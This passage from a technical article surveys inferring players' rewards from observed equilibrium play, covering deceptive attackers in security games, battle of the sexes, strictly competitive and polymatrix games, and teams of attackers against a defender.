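The defender chooses the probabilities ρ of its own actions and, for every action a and next state s′ it might see, a new list of bonuses ξ for the next round. The difference w(s′, ξ) − ξ(θ) caps what an attacker with intent θ can still earn from s′. After each round, the defender looks up the list for the a and s′ that occurred and solves the same problem again. The procedure doesn't use the attacker's strategy, and Zhang and colleagues state that the defender has "no need to know" it. Equilibrium strategies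 are interchangeable, so the resulting strategy is safe against every optimal attacker, whether the attacker signals its intent or hides it.

The defender still has to know the full list of possible intents, the reward function for each, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. It must also see every action the attacker takes, and the true intent has to be on the list.

The prior also matters, because it determines the starting bonuses. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) shows that, in the continuous-time version, the dual strategy is optimal in the original game if the starting list matches the slope of the value function at the prior. In the first example, if payoffs 1 have probability 1/5, the right caps are 0.64 under payoffs 1 and 0.04 under payoffs 2, for an expected loss of 0.16 per round. A defender who wrongly believes the prior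 is 1/2 caps both at 0.25 and may lose 0.25 per round instead of 0.16. If the prior is 1/2 and the defender believes it is 1/5, the defender may lose 0.34 per round instead of 0.25.

The defender also can't learn what the attacker wants from the second formula, because it gives a list of bonuses rather than a probability distribution over intents. To get a distribution, the defender must return to Bayes' rule and assume a strategy for the attacker. In the game with unknown stakes, player 2 can play perfectly by tossing a coin forever and never find out whether the stake is 1 or 2. Because the game is zero-sum, the choice among the attacker's optimal strategies doesn't harm the defender's play, but it can still harm the defender's inference about what the attacker wants.

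Whether a shared value exists depends on the setting. Aumann and Maschler showed that an infinitely repeated game may have no value if each player lacks some information. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) constructs a game with no value in which only one player lacks information, though the payoff in that game is not a discounted sum.

### The attack-graph experiment

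Zhang and colleagues test their method on random attack graphs, in which each node is a condition, such as control of a particular computer, and each edge is an exploit that may lead from one condition to another. Each round, the attacker chooses which exploits to attempt and the defender chooses which to block. The attacker's payoff is a reward for each newly achieved condition, which depends on the attacker's intent, minus a penalty for its attacks, plus the defender's penalty for its measures. The graphs have 6 to 10 nodes, and the largest produces a game with 64 states and 676 actions per player.

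The comparison defender first infers a reward from recorded equilibrium play, as in the methods of Lin and colleagues, and then treats that estimate as the truth. The attacker earned less on average against the new method than against this defender. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, an estimate from recorded play helps only if the attacker's goal has not changed since, so the experiment may mainly measure how much a defender loses by trusting a wrong estimate. A harder test would compare the new method with a defender who starts from the same prior and updates it without allowing for deception.

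Zhang and colleagues suggest that their defender does well because an attacker can deceive only for so long before it has to pursue its real goal. This makes sense for attack graphs, where each condition gives its reward only once and the attacker eventually runs out of other things to do. But in Pahl's first example, the attacker can hide forever and still win a quarter of the time.

### Later methods

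Researchers have since computed strategies for much larger games of this kind. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) points to a result that makes this feasible. With I possible payoffs, the informed player never needs to randomise among more than I actions at any point, and the other player never needs more than I + 1. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) uses the two formulas to solve a game in which player 1 wants to end up closer than player 2 to one of two targets, and only player 1 knows which. Player 1 may at first move as if it knew only the prior, and reveal the target later.

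These methods assume known lists of payoffs and exactly opposed players. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*. Their learner knows its own reward, plays against an expert whose reward it doesn't know, and estimates that reward from the expert's moves by maximum likelihood. It then adjusts its policy, plays again and updates the estimate. In a security game with partly shared interests, the learner scored −17.4, compared with −17.0 when both players knew the rewards and −20.1 for ordinary maximum-likelihood inference. Its lead of 2.7 over ordinary inference is smaller than the reported spread of its score, ±3.6.

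The scores are also hard to interpret, because Mao and colleagues compute both players' policies from the learned rewards. The learner therefore plays against a copy of the expert based on those rewards. In another of their games, the learner scored 13.1 with ordinary inference but 5.0 when both players knew the rewards, probably because the copied opponent played badly.

Their model leaves out deception, which motivated the work of Zhang and colleagues. The expert's policy depends only on the current state of the game, so the expert can't consider the learner's beliefs or plan to mislead it. The likelihood also requires each pair of rewards to produce a single policy, but a game with partly shared interests may have several equilibria with different payoffs.

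## What fails when the game is not zero-sum

Battle of the sexes is the standard example of a game with partly shared interests. Two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera and player 2 prefers the football. Neither enjoys going alone.

| | Player 2: opera | Player 2: football |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

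It is an equilibrium for both people to go to the opera, and another for both to go to the football. In a third equilibrium, each person goes to their own favourite event with probability 2/3, so they miss each other with probability 5/9 and each has an expected payoff of 2/3.

### What the analyst loses

Player 1 gets 2, 1 or 2/3, depending on the equilibrium. An algorithm that compares the observed players with a computed equilibrium, as Wang and Klabjan's does, can therefore reject the true payoffs even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose the couple always goes to the opera, but the algorithm computes the football equilibrium. The observed player 1 earns 0 against the computed player 2, which is 1 less than the equilibrium payoff. The observed player 2 also earns 0 against the computed player 1, which is 2 less. The true payoffs have a total shortfall of 3, while a payoff of zero everywhere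 has none.

Combining strategies from different equilibria also no longer guarantees an equilibrium. If the analyst takes player 1's choice from an opera session and player 2's from a football session, the pair (opera, football) gives both players 0, and each would gain 1 by joining the other. An analyst who mistakes this pair for an equilibrium infers that player 1 likes opera alone at least as much as football with player 2, which rules out the true payoffs.

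Pooling hides the conflict between the two people. Suppose they take turns, going to the opera one evening and the football the next. An analyst who treats the pooled frequencies as a mixed equilibrium, as in the coordination game, concludes that each person likes the two events equally. More generally, if they spend a share s of evenings at the opera, the analyst infers that the ratio of the opera payoff to the football payoff is (1 − s)/s for both people. The true ratios are 2 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2, so no value of s gives the right answer for both.

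Computing the likelihood of observed behavior requires a stated rule for which equilibrium the players select. In battle of the sexes, under the true payoffs, the probability of finding both people at the opera is 1 in the opera equilibrium, 0 in the football equilibrium and 2/9 in the mixed one. Suppose a rival theory says that both people always choose the opera. Seeing them both there one evening is no evidence for the rival theory if the rule selects the opera equilibrium, conclusive evidence if it selects the football equilibrium, and evidence of 4.5 to 1 if it selects the mixed one. Zero-sum games with several minimax pairs have this problem too, but almost any small change to their payoffs leaves a single pair, whereas all three equilibria in battle of the sexes survive every small enough change.

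The analyst can still apply the equilibrium conditions to one session at a time, or use exploitability, since neither involves a computed equilibrium.

### Interchangeable strategies without a shared value

When a game is not zero-sum, its equilibria can give a player different payoffs even if their strategies are still interchangeable. This happens in the three-column game if player 1 gets a bonus of 5 whenever player 2 sits out.

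| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails | Player 2: sit out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 5, 0 |

Player 1 gets the bonus whether they play heads or tails, so it gives them no reason to change strategy. Player 2's payoffs are the same as before. In equilibrium, therefore, player 1 still tosses a fair coin, and player 2 still uses (q, q, 1 − 2q) for any q from 0 to 1/2. But player 1 now earns 5(1 − 2q), which is 5 if player 2 always sits out and 0 if player 2 never does.

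This game is strategically equivalent to the original one, meaning that each player ranks their own strategies the same way in both games, whatever the opponent does. Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action preserves this ranking, so neither change affects which strategies form an equilibrium. If such changes can turn a game into a zero-sum game, the original game's equilibria are therefore interchangeable, and an analyst can pool its sessions as safely as those of a zero-sum game.

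Battle of the sexes isn't such a game. Player 1 gains 2 by choosing the opera over the football when player 2 is at the opera, and loses 1 by that choice when player 2 is at the football. Player 2's move from the football to the opera therefore raises player 1's gain from choosing the opera by 3, and the same holds with the players swapped. In a zero-sum game with two actions each, these two changes always add up to zero, and neither positive rescaling nor bonuses can change their signs.

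Strategic equivalence within one state does not guarantee that equilibria are interchangeable in a Markov game. Suppose there is no discounting, and player 1 first chooses between taking a payoff of 2, which ends the game, and entering the game with the bonus. If player 2 always sits out, entering is worth 5, so player 1 enters. If player 2 always tosses a coin, entering is worth 0, so player 1 takes the 2. Both pairs of policies are equilibria, but if an analyst combines player 1's policy from the first with player 2's from the second, player 1 enters and earns 0 instead of 2. The bonus doesn't affect behaviour in its own state, but it affects player 1's earlier choice, so the equilibria are not interchangeable.

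### Strictly competitive games

Keeping both properties requires the players' interests to be opposed in a stronger sense. A game is strictly competitive if any change of mixed strategies that helps one player hurts the other, and any change that leaves one player's expected payoff the same leaves the other's the same. The game with the bonus is not strictly competitive, because player 2 can raise player 1's payoff from 0 to 5 by sitting out, without lowering their own.

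Robert Aumann stated that strictly competitive games are just zero-sum games with the payoffs measured differently, and textbooks repeated the claim without proof. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved it. Write A for player 1's payoffs and B for player 2's losses. Their theorem states that a game is strictly competitive only if

B = λA + μ,

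where λ is a positive number and μ is a constant added to every entry. Player 2 may count in different units from player 1 and start from a different zero, but nothing else can differ. All equilibria then give player 1 the same payoff, and they all give player 2 the same payoff, even though the two payoffs need not add up to zero. As the forum post *zero sum is a misnomer* puts it geometrically, the outcomes fall on a line of negative slope when one plots the players' payoffs against each other.

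One of their two proofs starts by rescaling A and B so that the entries of each run from 0 to 1. Strict competition implies that the two matrices have ones in the same cells and zeros in the same cells. Suppose the matrices still differ, and take the cell where they differ most. By mixing between a cell with a one and a cell with a zero, the players can give player 1 the payoff of the chosen cell. Strict competition then implies that player 2's loss also equals the loss in that cell, so the average difference between the matrices over the mixture must equal the largest difference. But the mixture puts some weight on a cell where both matrices contain a one, which makes the average smaller than the largest difference, a contradiction.

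The definition has to cover mixed strategies. In the following game, the players rank the four outcomes in exactly opposite orders.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 10 | 2, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, player 1 expects a payoff of 1.5 and player 2 about 1.8. Both would gain if player 1 instead chose bottom and player 2 chose left one time in five, since they would then expect 1.6 and 2.8.

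### A false zero-sum assumption

An analyst who wrongly assumes that a game is zero-sum can't detect the mistake from a single equilibrium, because some zero-sum game always fits it. The zero matrix always fits, and so do some nonzero matrices whenever both players have at least two actions. For example, each cell can be the product of a row number and a column number, where the row numbers average to zero under player 1's strategy and the column numbers average to zero under player 2's. Every action then earns 0 against the opponent's observed strategy, so the observed strategies are minimax.

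For the mixed equilibrium of battle of the sexes, suitable numbers are 1 and −2 for the rows and 2 and −1 for the columns. Player 1 then receives the following payoffs, and player 2 receives their negatives.

| | Player 2: opera | Player 2: football |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: opera | 2 | −1 |
| Player 1: football | −4 | 2 |

The observed strategies are the only minimax pair of this game. An analyst who adopted the game would conclude that player 1 is pursuing player 2, who is trying to escape.

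Noisy play doesn't reveal the error either, because a zero-sum game can fit any observed frequencies x and y in which every action appears. The zero-sum matrix with entries τ log xᵢ − τ log yⱼ has exactly those frequencies as its logit equilibrium at noise level τ.

Assuming that a game is zero-sum does the most damage when the players could help each other. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma both players receive 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other 0. Both players defect in the only equilibrium. A zero-sum matrix fits this behaviour if neither player would gain by cooperating alone. But no zero-sum matrix can represent both players gaining 2 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Both would want to sign an enforceable contract to cooperate, but an analyst with a zero-sum model would predict that at least one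 of them has nothing to gain from signing.

Several kinds of data could reveal the mistake, including play at a second equilibrium. If the couple is at the opera in some sessions and at the football in others, a zero-sum analyst must conclude that the two mismatched pairs are also equilibria and that all four outcomes have the same value. Such a constant payoff matrix would mean that neither person cares where anyone goes. Seeing both people hurry to change their plans after a mismatch would contradict that.

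The analyst can also watch each player respond to opponents who use different strategies. In a two-action zero-sum game, if player 1 becomes keener on action A when player 2 chooses action B more often, player 2 must become less keen on B when player 1 chooses A more often. The couple would fail this test because each becomes keener on the opera when the other goes there.

Some games that are not zero-sum pass every test of this kind. Consider another prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The 3 depends only on the opponent's action, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game in which cooperating transfers 1 to the other player. No record of one-shot choices, against any opponents, can distinguish the two games, but repeated play can. If players value each round at more than a third of the one before,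 they can sustain cooperation in the true game by threatening to defect forever after a defection. In the zero-sum version, no equilibrium includes cooperation, because a player who always defects would profit whenever the other cooperated.

Freihaut and Ramponi prove a related result for noisy players whose reward in each state is the sum of two parts, one that depends on their own action and one that depends on the opponent's. An analyst who observes two Markov games with the same rewards can identify them up to a constant, provided the games' dynamics satisfy a rank condition. The part that depends on the opponent's action has no direct effect on a player's choice within a state, but it affects what later states are worth and therefore which states the player tries to reach.

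### Assuming a different kind of equilibrium

Instead of assuming that a game is zero-sum, an analyst can assume that the players reach a particular kind of equilibrium. Lin and colleagues develop a method for each of five solution concepts in general-sum Markov games.

| Solution concept | What the players are assumed to do |
|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | Maximise their total payoff, even at a cost to one of them |
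| Adversarial equilibrium | Play a Nash equilibrium in which no change by one player can hurt the other |
| Coordination equilibrium | Play a Nash equilibrium that gives each player their highest possible payoff |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | Play the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | Play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff |

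Adversarial and coordination equilibria don't exist in every game, and battle of the sexes has neither. Lin and colleagues describe both as unique where they exist, and credit the proof for adversarial equilibria to Littman's *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001). However, more than one set of strategies may produce the unique payoffs.

Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both adversarial equilibria. Then

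u₁(x, y) ≤ u₁(x, y′) ≤ u₁(x′, y′).

At (x, y), a change by player 2 can't hurt player 1, which gives the first inequality. At (x′, y′), player 1 can't gain by switching to x, which gives the second. Exchanging the two equilibria reverses the inequalities, so all three payoffs are equal, and the same argument works for player 2. Therefore x is a best reply to y′ and y′ is a best reply to x, so adversarial equilibria are interchangeable. They have both properties of zero-sum equilibria even when the payoffs don't add up to zero. But every equilibrium of a zero-sum game is adversarial, including all those of the three-column game, so the players may still have a continuum of strategies.

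Coordination equilibria all have the same value for a simpler reason, since each player gets the highest payoff in the game. Their strategies need not be interchangeable, however. Suppose two people each receive 1 for meeting at either of two events. Both meetings are coordination equilibria, but if an analyst pairs one person's strategy from the first with the other's from the second, the two go to different events.

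The other three concepts fix only the total payoff. Battle of the sexes is a counterexample to Lin and colleagues' claim that these solutions always exist and are unique. Going to the opera together and going to the football together both give a total of 3, the highest possible, so each is a cooperative strategy, a utilitarian correlated equilibrium and a utilitarian Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets 2 at the opera and 1 at the football. Raising player 1's opera payoff to 2.01 would break the tie, but the analyst's prediction would then depend on a difference of 0.01.

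For the first three concepts in the table, the conditions on the rewards are linear. The analyst can find the fitting rewards closest to a Gaussian prior with the same kind of quadratic program as in the zero-sum case, the main change being that each player has a separate reward vector. With separate vectors, the conditions for adversarial equilibrium can represent the prisoner's dilemma correctly. Mutual defection is an adversarial equilibrium because a player only benefits if the opponent switches to cooperation, and the conditions don't constrain either player's payoff for mutual cooperation. The observations don't show that mutual cooperation would benefit both players, but an analyst whose prior includes this possibility doesn't have to rule it out.

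For the two utilitarian equilibria, Lin and colleagues have linear conditions under which the observed policies are an equilibrium, but none that make it the best one. They therefore use a linear program whose objective favours rewards under which the observed policies seem likely to be the best. Let V(s) be the players' total expected reward from state s, and let y(s) be a bound on the total they could get by jointly choosing other actions for one round. The program maximises the sum over states of

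V(s) − λ(y(s) − V(s)),

minus a penalty that favours rewards of zero. The term with λ keeps the observed play close to the best joint play. On its own, it would be satisfied by zero rewards, so the program also maximises V.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this objective errs in the opposite direction from a zero-sum model. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and therefore also the utilitarian one, so the analyst's assumption about behaviour is correct. But if the analyst caps all payoffs at 1 and uses a mild penalty, the program gives both players 1 for mutual defection and 0 for everything else. The analyst then concludes that the players have reached the best possible outcome for both.

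### The grid-world results

Lin and colleagues test four of the methods on two small grid games in which players A and B move one square at a time and try to get home. Each player receives 1 on arrival, except in the version for coordination equilibria, where neither receives anything unless both arrive together. The table shows the error in the inferred rewards for the first game, where the players have separate homes. The comparison methods are single-player inverse reinforcement learning and Reddy and colleagues' decentralised method.

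| Solution concept | Matching method | Single-player method | Decentralised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

An error of zero is surprising because so many rewards fit the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues attribute the good results to moves that always succeed, to policies computed for exactly the equilibrium that the method assumes, and to strong prior information with tuned penalties. The true rewards are also zero almost everywhere, which is the pattern the penalty favours. The experiment shows that the method can work when the analyst's assumptions are right, but it doesn't measure the error when they are wrong.

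Accurate rewards did not always lead to good play, either. The rewards inferred for the cooperative strategy had tiny errors in both games, but with them the mean squared shortfall in the players' total value was 0.099 in the first game and 0.00025 in the second.

The results also depend on knowing the policies in every state. When Lin and colleagues hid the policies in one of the first game's 72 states and assumed random moves there, the utilitarian Nash method's error rose from 0 to 0.052. With ten states hidden, the error reached 0.116, which is higher than the decentralised method's error with complete data.

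One experiment tested the adversarial method on the soccer game, where the players used minimax policies but the analyst did not know that the game was zero-sum. With the strong covariance and the medium or strong prior mean, an agent using the inferred rewards won about as often as an opponent who knew the true ones. With the weak mean, it won only 35 per cent of decided games when the ball always changed hands in a collision. In the earlier experiment, an agent using rewards inferred by the zero-sum method won about half with the same covariance and a similar mean. Knowing that a game is zero-sum therefore seems to help most when the analyst knows little else about the rewards.

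### One equilibrium, games of different character

Fu and colleagues avoid choosing among solution concepts by reducing the game to a single-player problem for each player, with the opponents fixed at their observed behaviour. The analyst therefore learns nothing about how a player would respond to opponents who behaved differently.

The game of chicken illustrates this. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 0 each, and if neither does, they crash and get −10 each. The method infers the following rewards from an observed equilibrium in which player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight.

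| | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: swerve | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| Player 1: straight | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

Each player's inferred reward depends only on their own action. Player 1 seems to enjoy swerving and player 2 to enjoy going straight, so the observed outcome looks best for both. Fu and colleagues call this a cooperative game. If a driver who always swerves replaced player 2, the real player 1 would go straight and get 1, but an agent using the inferred reward would still swerve and get 0.

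A zero-sum model would make a different error, getting the payoffs for a crash wrong. The true payoffs add up to zero in the other three outcomes, so the model could get those right. But if it gave player 1 the correct payoff of −10 for a crash, it would have to give player 2 a payoff of 10.

Fu and colleagues prove that in one-shot games, players who plan with the inferred rewards end up close to an equilibrium of the true game. The proof assumes that anyone who plans with an inferred reward earns about as much as the observed player would, under every possible reward. This assumption is strong when the observed player mixes. A reward that explains the mixing exactly makes the player indifferent between the actions in use, so an agent planning with it could choose any one of them every time. An entropy bonus removes this choice by making the best reply unique.

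The proof does not cover Markov games in which players affect each other's states, so an experiment tested one, Keep-Away. One player tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The adversary also gets a small reward of its own for being near the landmark, so the game is not exactly zero-sum. The largest gain either player could make by deviating was 0.067 on average, compared with 0.011 for the original experts and 41.3 for random policies.

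In a zero-sum game, these gains would imply nearly equal payoffs, because every approximate equilibrium must give each player close to their value of the game. But player 1's return was −6.50 with the inferred rewards and −3.84 with the experts. Either it matters that the game is not zero-sum, or the gradient descent search missed some profitable deviations.

Fu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a player's best attainable payoff under the inferred reward should be close to the best attainable under the true reward, whatever strategies the opponents use. They describe this standard as unaffected by changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same. The bonus of 5 in the three-column game is an exception, because it never changes player 1's one-shot behaviour but raises the best attainable payoff whenever player 2 might sit out. They suggest meeting the standard by observing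 the same player against different opponents or by restricting the form of the reward, as they did in the auction.

Freihaut and Ramponi make the same point about the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behavior. Besides the matrix that removes the hare equilibrium from the stag hunt, they give another that fits two hunters who both choose stag.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
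| Hunter 1: stag | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

This matrix turns a game in which each hunter does best by matching the other's choice into one that resembles chicken, because it has an equilibrium in which one hunter chooses stag and the other hare. Suppose that in the true game each hunter gets 2 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always gets 1, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. If one hunted stag and the other hare, each would then want to switch.

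In a Markov game, the harm from such a mistake can accumulate. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a stag hunt in which the first round determines the state the hunters stay in afterwards. They prove that even if the analyst observes an exact equilibrium and picks a non-constant reward that fits it, an equilibrium of the inferred game can have a Nash gap on the order of 1/(1 − γ) in the true game.

Zero-sum games can also have this problem. If player 2 always sits out in the three-column game, a matrix in which player 1 wins 1 after every toss also fits the observed play. An agent who plans with that matrix may always play heads, and a player 2 who notices will win every round.

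Both groups suggest using more than one equilibrium, and in battle of the sexes this works well if the analyst keeps the sessions from each equilibrium separate. The opera and football sessions show only that each person gains, or at least doesn't lose, by joining the other. The mixed-equilibrium sessions show how large the gain at one event is relative to the other. Player 2 goes to the opera a third of the time and player 1 is indifferent, so joining player 2 at the opera must be worth twice as much to player 1 as joining player 2 at the football. The ratio for player 2 is the reverse. The analyst then knows everything about the payoffs that could affect one-shot behaviour, but learning these ratios requires the couple to sometimes play the mixed equilibrium, which gives both of them lower payoffs than the other two equilibria.

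## Teams and games with more than two players

With three or more players, "zero-sum" means only that the payoffs add up to zero, so two players can both gain while a third loses.

### A third player who only pays

Suppose a parent pays for the couple's evening in battle of the sexes. The parent makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the couple's payoffs, which is −3 if the two meet and 0 if they miss each other. The three payoffs now always add up to zero, but the couple's incentives are the same as before, so the three equilibria remain. They still have different payoffs, and combining one person's strategy from one equilibrium with the other person's from another need not produce an equilibrium.

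Any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the others' payoffs. Any problem that arises in two-player general-sum games can therefore arise in three-player zero-sum games. One such problem is the difficulty of computing an equilibrium, as Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*.

The zero-sum assumption may then not help an analyst infer rewards. It halves the number of unknown payoffs in a two-player game, but in the game with the parent it doesn't restrict the couple's payoffs at all, because whatever payoffs the analyst proposes for the couple, some payoff for the parent makes the total zero.

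### Games made of two-player contests

Cai and colleagues study a class of games in which part of the protection remains. In a polymatrix game, each player plays several two-player games at once, uses the same action in all of them and receives the sum of the payoffs. The game is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever they do.

The game with the parent is not of this kind. If it were, the parent's payoff would be the sum of one part that depends only on player 1's choice and another that depends only on player 2's. The payoff's total over the two outcomes where the couple meet would then equal its total over the two where they don't, but those totals are −6 and 0.

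The whole game can be zero-sum even if the separate contests are not. In an example from Cai and colleagues, several evaders each choose an exit, and several inspectors each guard one exit in their own area. An evader wins 1 if nobody inspects the chosen exit, and otherwise the inspector there wins 1. All the players' payoffs together always add up to the number of evaders, so subtracting that number from one player's payoff makes the whole game zero-sum. Yet in some of the contests between one evader and one inspector, the total payoff varies. Cai and colleagues prove that one can always rearrange the payoffs so that every contest has a constant total and every player's overall payoff stays the same.

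They also check which properties of two-player zero-sum games carry over.

| Property | Two players | Polymatrix, three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium | Yes | No |
| Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable | Yes | No |
| Equilibrium strategies secure the best guaranteed payoff | Yes | No |
| The equilibria form a convex set | Yes | Yes |
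| The separate action frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium | Yes | Yes |

Payoffs can differ between equilibria even when the strategies are interchangeable. Suppose three players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 always shows heads. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise, and player 2 wins 1 from player 3 if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise. In every equilibrium, player 3 shows heads and player 2 shows tails with some probability t between 1/2 and 1. Only player 2 has more than one equilibrium strategy, so the strategies are interchangeable. Player 2 expects 0 whatever the value of t, but a higher t moves money from player 1, who expects 1 − 2t, to player 3, who expects 2t − 1.

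Player 3's strategy in this game is also unsafe. Player 3 can guarantee an average of 0 only by flipping a fair coin, and no equilibrium includes that strategy. The two-player methods require a player's strategy to secure that player's equilibrium payoff against every opponent. An analyst who applied this requirement to player 3 would therefore reject the true payoffs whenever t is above 1/2. The weaker Nash conditions, which hold the opponents' strategies fixed, remain valid.

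In a second example from Cai and colleagues, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, but interchangeability fails. Three players each show one coin and play matching pennies against both of the others. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to match player 1, while the other player in each pair wants the coins to differ. The players are in equilibrium exactly when all three show heads with the same probability, and each then has an expected payoff of 0. But if player 1 uses the strategy from the equilibrium where everyone shows tails, and the others use theirs from the one where everyone shows heads, player 3 gets −2 and could get 2 by switching to tails.

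Three players who each choose heads or tails can never have just one equilibrium in which they all randomise. In each two-player contest, player 2's choice affects how much player 1 prefers heads by exactly as much as player 1's choice affects player 2, but with the opposite sign. These effects form an antisymmetric 3 × 3 matrix, whose determinant is always zero, so the players can shift their probabilities together in some direction and all remain indifferent between their actions. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) proves more generally that a zero-sum polymatrix game never has a unique equilibrium if strategies can be any lists of numbers, not only probabilities, and the lists have an odd combined length. With ordinary probabilities, though, random payoffs almost never let all three players randomise, so this kind of continuum of equilibria still requires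 special payoffs.

### What an analyst can still pool

Pooling complete sessions remains safe in zero-sum polymatrix games. A player's average payoff from a fixed action depends on how often each opponent uses each action, not on whether the opponents' choices are correlated. If no player could have gained on average with a fixed action in the pooled record, then no player can gain by deviating when everyone chooses independently at their pooled frequencies, because the payoffs add up to zero in both cases. When three quarters of the sessions in the three-coin game settle on heads and the rest on tails, each player shows heads three quarters of the time, and these frequencies form an equilibrium.

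The analyst can no longer safely combine one player's strategy from one session with the other players' strategies from another. If the analyst sees player 1 in a tails session and players 2 and 3 in a heads session, the conditions imply that player 3 does at least as well with heads as with tails, but in the true game player 3 would earn four more with tails. The same problem arises if the analyst pools many sessions but player 1's records come from a different selection of sessions than the other players' records.

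Noise restores a unique equilibrium here too. Suppose every player gets an entropy bonus and the game has two different equilibria, z and z′. Let each player in turn switch alone from their strategy in z to their strategy in z′, and do the same from z′ to z. Entropy makes best replies unique, so each switch by a player whose two strategies differ strictly lowers that player's payoff, including the bonus. The bonuses cancel when we add up all the switches, so the payoffs after the switches must total less than zero. But these payoffs include both sides of every contest between one player's strategy in z and an opponent's strategy in z′, each counted once. The constant totals of the contests therefore make the payoffs add up to zero, a contradiction. In the three-coin game, the only logit equilibrium is three fair coins.

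In Markov games, moving between states can destroy the pairwise structure. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, therefore require every state's continuation values to split into pairwise parts, whatever the later states are worth. With more than two players, the probability of each next state must then be a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. Only players who interact with everyone else can contribute a term, so if there is no such player, nobody's actions can affect the next state. Under these conditions, they prove that each player's own action frequencies in each state of a coarse correlated equilibrium, taken separately, again form a Nash equilibrium.

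Finding an equilibrium can still be hard. Park and colleagues prove that computing even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which makes an efficient general method very unlikely. The exception is a star-shaped network, where one central player interacts with all the others and they don't interact with each other. Such a game is effectively a two-player game because only the central player's actions affect the next state, so the outer players would behave the same way if a single opponent controlled them all. The central player therefore has a unique value, like player 2 in the first coin game, who gets 0 in every equilibrium while the payoffs of players 1 and 3 vary.

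### Two attackers and one defender

Polymatrix games exclude cooperation in which an action is rewarded only if two players take it together. Suppose two attackers each choose site A or site B, and a defender guards one site. The attackers share a prize, worth a at site A or b at site B, only if they choose the same site and the defender guards the other. The defender then loses the value of the prize.

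An analyst knows these rules but not the prizes, and finds that each attacker goes to A one time in three. The defender sometimes guards each site, so both options must have the same expected loss. Guarding B fails when both attackers are at A, and guarding A fails when both are at B. Therefore

P(both at A) × a = P(both at B) × b.

The two probabilities depend on whether the attackers follow a shared signal that the defender can't see or randomise separately.

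| | Both at A | Both at B | At different sites | Inferred a/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| Separate choices | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 4 |

We can't tell from the defender's choices whether the attackers have a signal or act separately. The defender must guard A two thirds of the time to make the attackers indifferent between the sites, both when they have a signal and a/b = 2 and when they act separately and a/b = 4. All three players' choice frequencies are the same in both cases. With five attackers who must all choose the same site, the same frequencies would give a/b = 32 under the separate model but still 2 under the signal model.

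The analyst can solve this problem with records of where both attackers went in the same round, since separate attackers end up at different sites in four rounds out of nine. The analyst can count how often both attackers are at each site and put those frequencies into the equation, without assuming anything about the signal. But this works only if the players are at an equilibrium where the defender is indifferent, and separate attackers also have equilibria where the defender is not.

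Suppose a/b really is 4 and the attackers choose separately. If both attackers always go to A and the defender always guards A, the attackers score nothing. This is an equilibrium, because an attacker who switches to B arrives there alone and still scores nothing, and the defender would lose the amount a by leaving A. In another equilibrium, each attacker goes to A with probability 1/3 and the team earns a/9 on average. The equilibria therefore have different values, even though the game is zero-sum between the team and the defender.

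Pooling the sessions also fails. If half the sessions settle on everyone at A and half on everyone at B, all three players choose A half the time. Those frequencies form an equilibrium only if a = b, so the analyst rules out the true ratio. The attackers always choose the same site, which makes them look like a coordinated team. But the analyst could notice that the defender always guards the site they attack, so they never score.

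### The best a separate team can do

Attackers who have to randomise separately can still look for the strategies with the highest guaranteed payoff. Suppose they go to A with probabilities p and q. When b = a/4, they are guaranteed the smaller of pq × a and (1 − p)(1 − q) × a/4. If this guarantee is V, then pq is at least V/a and (1 − p)(1 − q) is at least 4V/a. For any two probabilities,

√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) ≤ 1,

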